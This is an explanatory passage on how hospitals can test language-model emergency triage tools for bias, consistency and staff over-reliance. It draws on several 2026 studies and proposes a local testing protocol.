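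Even careful studies can include too few of the most urgent cases. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (November 2026) sets out a broader way to test patient-facing triage tools, covering the urgency level, the diagnosis, the advice to the patient, the summary for the clinician and whether repeated outputs agree. But only five of its 40 written cases are at ESI level 1, so a tool that got all five right could still miss as many as half of such patients. A separate analysis of 10,030 cases can measure the urgency level much more precisely, but not the quality of the advice.

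### Changing one detail in the record

A hospital may also want to know whether a model treats two patients differently for a bad reason. The usual test is to change a single detail of a case and compare the model's answers. Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and colleagues made 221,556 such comparisons using emergency records and published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of three open-source language models using real patient records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked each model which patient should go first. With neutral clinical information, all three models chose the patient who later got worse well over half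 the time. The researchers then added one of 18 kinds of detail to that patient's summary and counted how often the model switched to the other patient.

Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that a history of frequent emergency visits caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Both figures are the highest for any combination of model and hospital, so the typical effect was smaller. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

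Jarrett and colleagues counted a changed answer as harmful only if it moved priority away from the patient who actually deteriorated. This addresses a common objection to this kind of test, that a changed answer may be correct because psychiatric history and age can matter medically.

The comparison of wording is less convincing. Stigmatising phrases did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more damage than neutral ones, but some of the pairs do not describe the same facts. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, while "Active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes a patient with different medical risks. Part of the gap may come from these medical differences rather than from the stigmatising wording.

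Another October study seems to contradict the finding on race. Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang set up 20 teams of language models that discussed each case before deciding, using five models and four ways of organising the discussion. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that adding the word "Black" to otherwise identical notes made the decisions more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and made no difference in the other three.

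Both results can be right, because the second study measured shifts in urgency in either direction, while Jarrett and colleagues looked for shifts that harmed the patient who got worse. A shift towards more urgency might offset some human error, since the audit Basu describes found that staff under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients. But moving one patient up a queue moves others down, and a word unrelated to how ill a patient is should not determine the order.

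The ChatGPT Health test adds two more examples. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when a remark played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without one. The second example, which few testers would think to check for, involved a patient who was thinking of suicide and had identified a method. The service displayed its crisis message in all 16 runs when the case contained only the patient's account, but in none of the 16 when the case also included laboratory results and vital signs.

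During an epidemic, the details worth testing include vaccination status, a recent trip abroad, a care-home address and a job in a hospital. Some are clinically relevant, and staff also have strong feelings about some of them, which show in their notes.

### Software built for emergency triage

Companies and hospitals have also trained models for emergency departments. These usually take a fixed set of inputs, such as age, vital signs and the main complaint, and estimate the patient's risk of needing intensive care or admission. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published up to the end of 2025. Four studies that predicted critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients had a pooled AUROC of 0.874. The AUROC at another hospital would probably be between 0.80 and 0.92. In the four studies that compared AI directly with conventional triage, the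 AI model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

The 0.874 for the purpose-built models and the 0.95 to 0.99 in the language-model study come from different kinds of data, so they don't show that chatbots are better. The purpose-built models worked from real patients' records, with their gaps and wrong entries. The language models read short cases in which a doctor had already selected the important facts.

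Ashour and El-Banna also estimated that, over 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness and cause 45 to 120 more false escalations. They calculated these figures from assumed illness rates and thresholds, not from hospital observations, and they call for validation at several hospitals before routine use.

A department with 200 visits a day sees 10,000 patients in 50 days. It would find one more critically ill patient every one to four days, but would also make between 1 and 2.5 extra false escalations a day. If each falsely escalated patient occupied a resuscitation bay for two hours, they would use at most about five of the 96 bay-hours a department with four bays has each day. Most doctors would accept that on an ordinary day.

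The same tool could do much more harm in a surge. Suppose attendance doubles and the share of false escalations rises two and a half times, roughly as the share of patients with a sepsis alert did in spring 2020. The 12 extra false escalations a day would then take up a quarter of the department's bay time. If the bays were already full, each one would delay another patient, possibly one the tool had ranked correctly. The benefit would probably grow too, because more patients would be critically ill, but the review's estimate is not enough to tell whether it would grow faster than the harm.

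Levin et al. (2026) found that the estimated financial value of tools for speeding up emergency departments varied greatly with the method of calculation, and that the usual policy-level method substantially understates their value to a hospital's managers. A manager who sees only a supplier's estimate of savings should ask which method it used and whether it included the cost of false escalations.

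### How staff take the advice

These tests all measure the language model alone, without showing its answers to a nurse who is triaging a waiting patient, but the result for patients depends on what staff do with the advice.

Suppose 100 patients need life-saving care. Nurses recognise 67 of them, about the rate in the audit, and a model recognises 90. If staff treat a patient as urgent whenever either the nurse or the model rates them urgent, they will catch between 90 and 100, depending on how many patients both miss. If nurses instead downgrade patients the model rates as non-urgent, but never upgrade those it rates as urgent, they will catch between 57 and 67, so a model much better than the nurses could still make triage worse.

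The model and the nurse are likely to make some of the same mistakes. UT Southwestern points out that staff also take frequent visitors and psychiatric patients less seriously, and a model trained on human writing may have learned the same bias. Its agreement would then reassure a nurse who had underrated such a patient and should have looked again.

Explanations may make over-reliance worse, because a well-written paragraph gives a tired nurse reasons to agree with, which a bare score of 31 does not. ChatGPT Health gave clear and medically literate reasons for its wrong answers. For example, it told asthma patients that they could still speak in full sentences, which was true but irrelevant. Lee and colleagues, however, count a model's ability to explain itself as an advantage, and the INFORMS article treats sound reasoning as a basis for trust.

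Doctors act on advice that carries a warning, as they did with UC San Diego's pneumonia model, so a disclaimer on a chatbot is unlikely to stop them from acting on its advice.

The simplest protection is to have the nurse record a triage level before seeing the model's, and to let the model raise that level but never lower it. This increases over-triage, and some rushed nurses will enter any number to see the model's answer. A hospital can check for that by tracking how often the first and final levels differ. If they almost never do, either the model is adding nothing or staff are looking at its answer first.

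A hospital can also measure over-reliance directly in an afternoon or two. It might give 20 nurses 30 written cases each, with deliberately wrong advice on ten of them, which creates 200 chances to abandon a correct judgement. If nurses do so 30 times, the over-reliance rate is 15%. The hospital should compare that with how often good advice corrected a nurse's mistake. People are more careful when they know they are being tested, so the rate would probably be higher on a real night shift.

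### What a hospital could test within days

A useful test needs about 200 triage notes from the hospital's own records, half from patients who later needed critical care and half from patients who went home safely. Local notes have an advantage over published cases, which may be in the model's training data along with their answers. Staff should remove names from the notes and use a service whose contract covers patient data or a model that runs on the hospital's own computers, not a public chatbot.

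| Test | What staff do | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Run each note ten times in separate conversations | A critically ill patient gets a low level in any run | Faults that appear in fewer than one run in ten |
| One changed detail | Add one phrase to each note, and also rerun the unchanged note | Levels change more often than in the unchanged notes, mostly downwards | Details nobody thought of trying |
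| Past outcomes | Compare the model's level with the nurse's level and with what happened | The model misses patients whom nurses caught | Any disease absent from the old records |
| Fixed set-up | Record the model version, prompt and settings, and rerun all the notes weekly | Results move by more than the usual variation | Faults that were there from the start |

The unchanged copy in the second test is easy to forget, but it shows how often levels change by chance. If 6% of notes change level when nothing is different and 11% change when "17 visits in the past 12 months" is added, the phrase accounts for about five percentage points. Random variation should move patients up about as often as down, so if 16 of the 20 patients who change level move down, chance is an unlikely explanation.

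The ChatGPT Health team ran each combination of details only once. This is not a problem when comparing hundreds of responses, because random variation affects both sides equally. But nobody can tell whether one ketoacidosis patient got worse advice than another because of a detail in the message or by chance. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) combines changed details with repeated runs on 352 real emergency visits by children, and a hospital could copy that design.

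All of these results apply only to the set-up that staff tested, so the hospital has to keep the exact model version, prompt, reasoning setting and answer format unchanged. If someone rewords the prompt, even to improve it, the tool is untested again. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* shows how much the prompt alone can matter. Across 23 models, a more detailed prompt cut the variance between models 5.3-fold, which means that the typical difference shrank by more than half, and the more expensive models lost their advantage.

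Users cannot freeze the model in many consumer products. Users of ChatGPT Health could not choose the model or its settings, and OpenAI told Pulse that it continuously updates and refines the model. By July 2026 the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested was no longer available, so Yamin and colleagues could not repeat the test on it. A hospital can get more control by paying for access to a dated version, which it can use until the supplier retires it, or by downloading an open model, which changes only when somebody replaces the files.

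An argument against freezing is that a frozen model keeps its old faults, and the newer models did much better on the asthma attack. The hospital can test the new version on the stored notes while staff keep using the old one, and switch once it has the results. Running 200 notes ten times each produces 2,000 short answers, which a computer can collect and count in a day if the prompt specifies a fixed format.

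These checks would miss some problems. Old notes contain no patients with the new disease, so the first weeks of an outbreak are still a trial on real patients. Nurses who know that a model reads their notes may also leave out a phrase that lowers a patient's priority or add one that raises it. Most tests have the model assess patients singly or in pairs, but a nurse in a crowded department may paste in 30 notes at once and ask for a ranking. To test that, staff would have to gather the notes of patients who were waiting together on several past evenings, shuffle each set and check whether the model still ranks the same patients highest.
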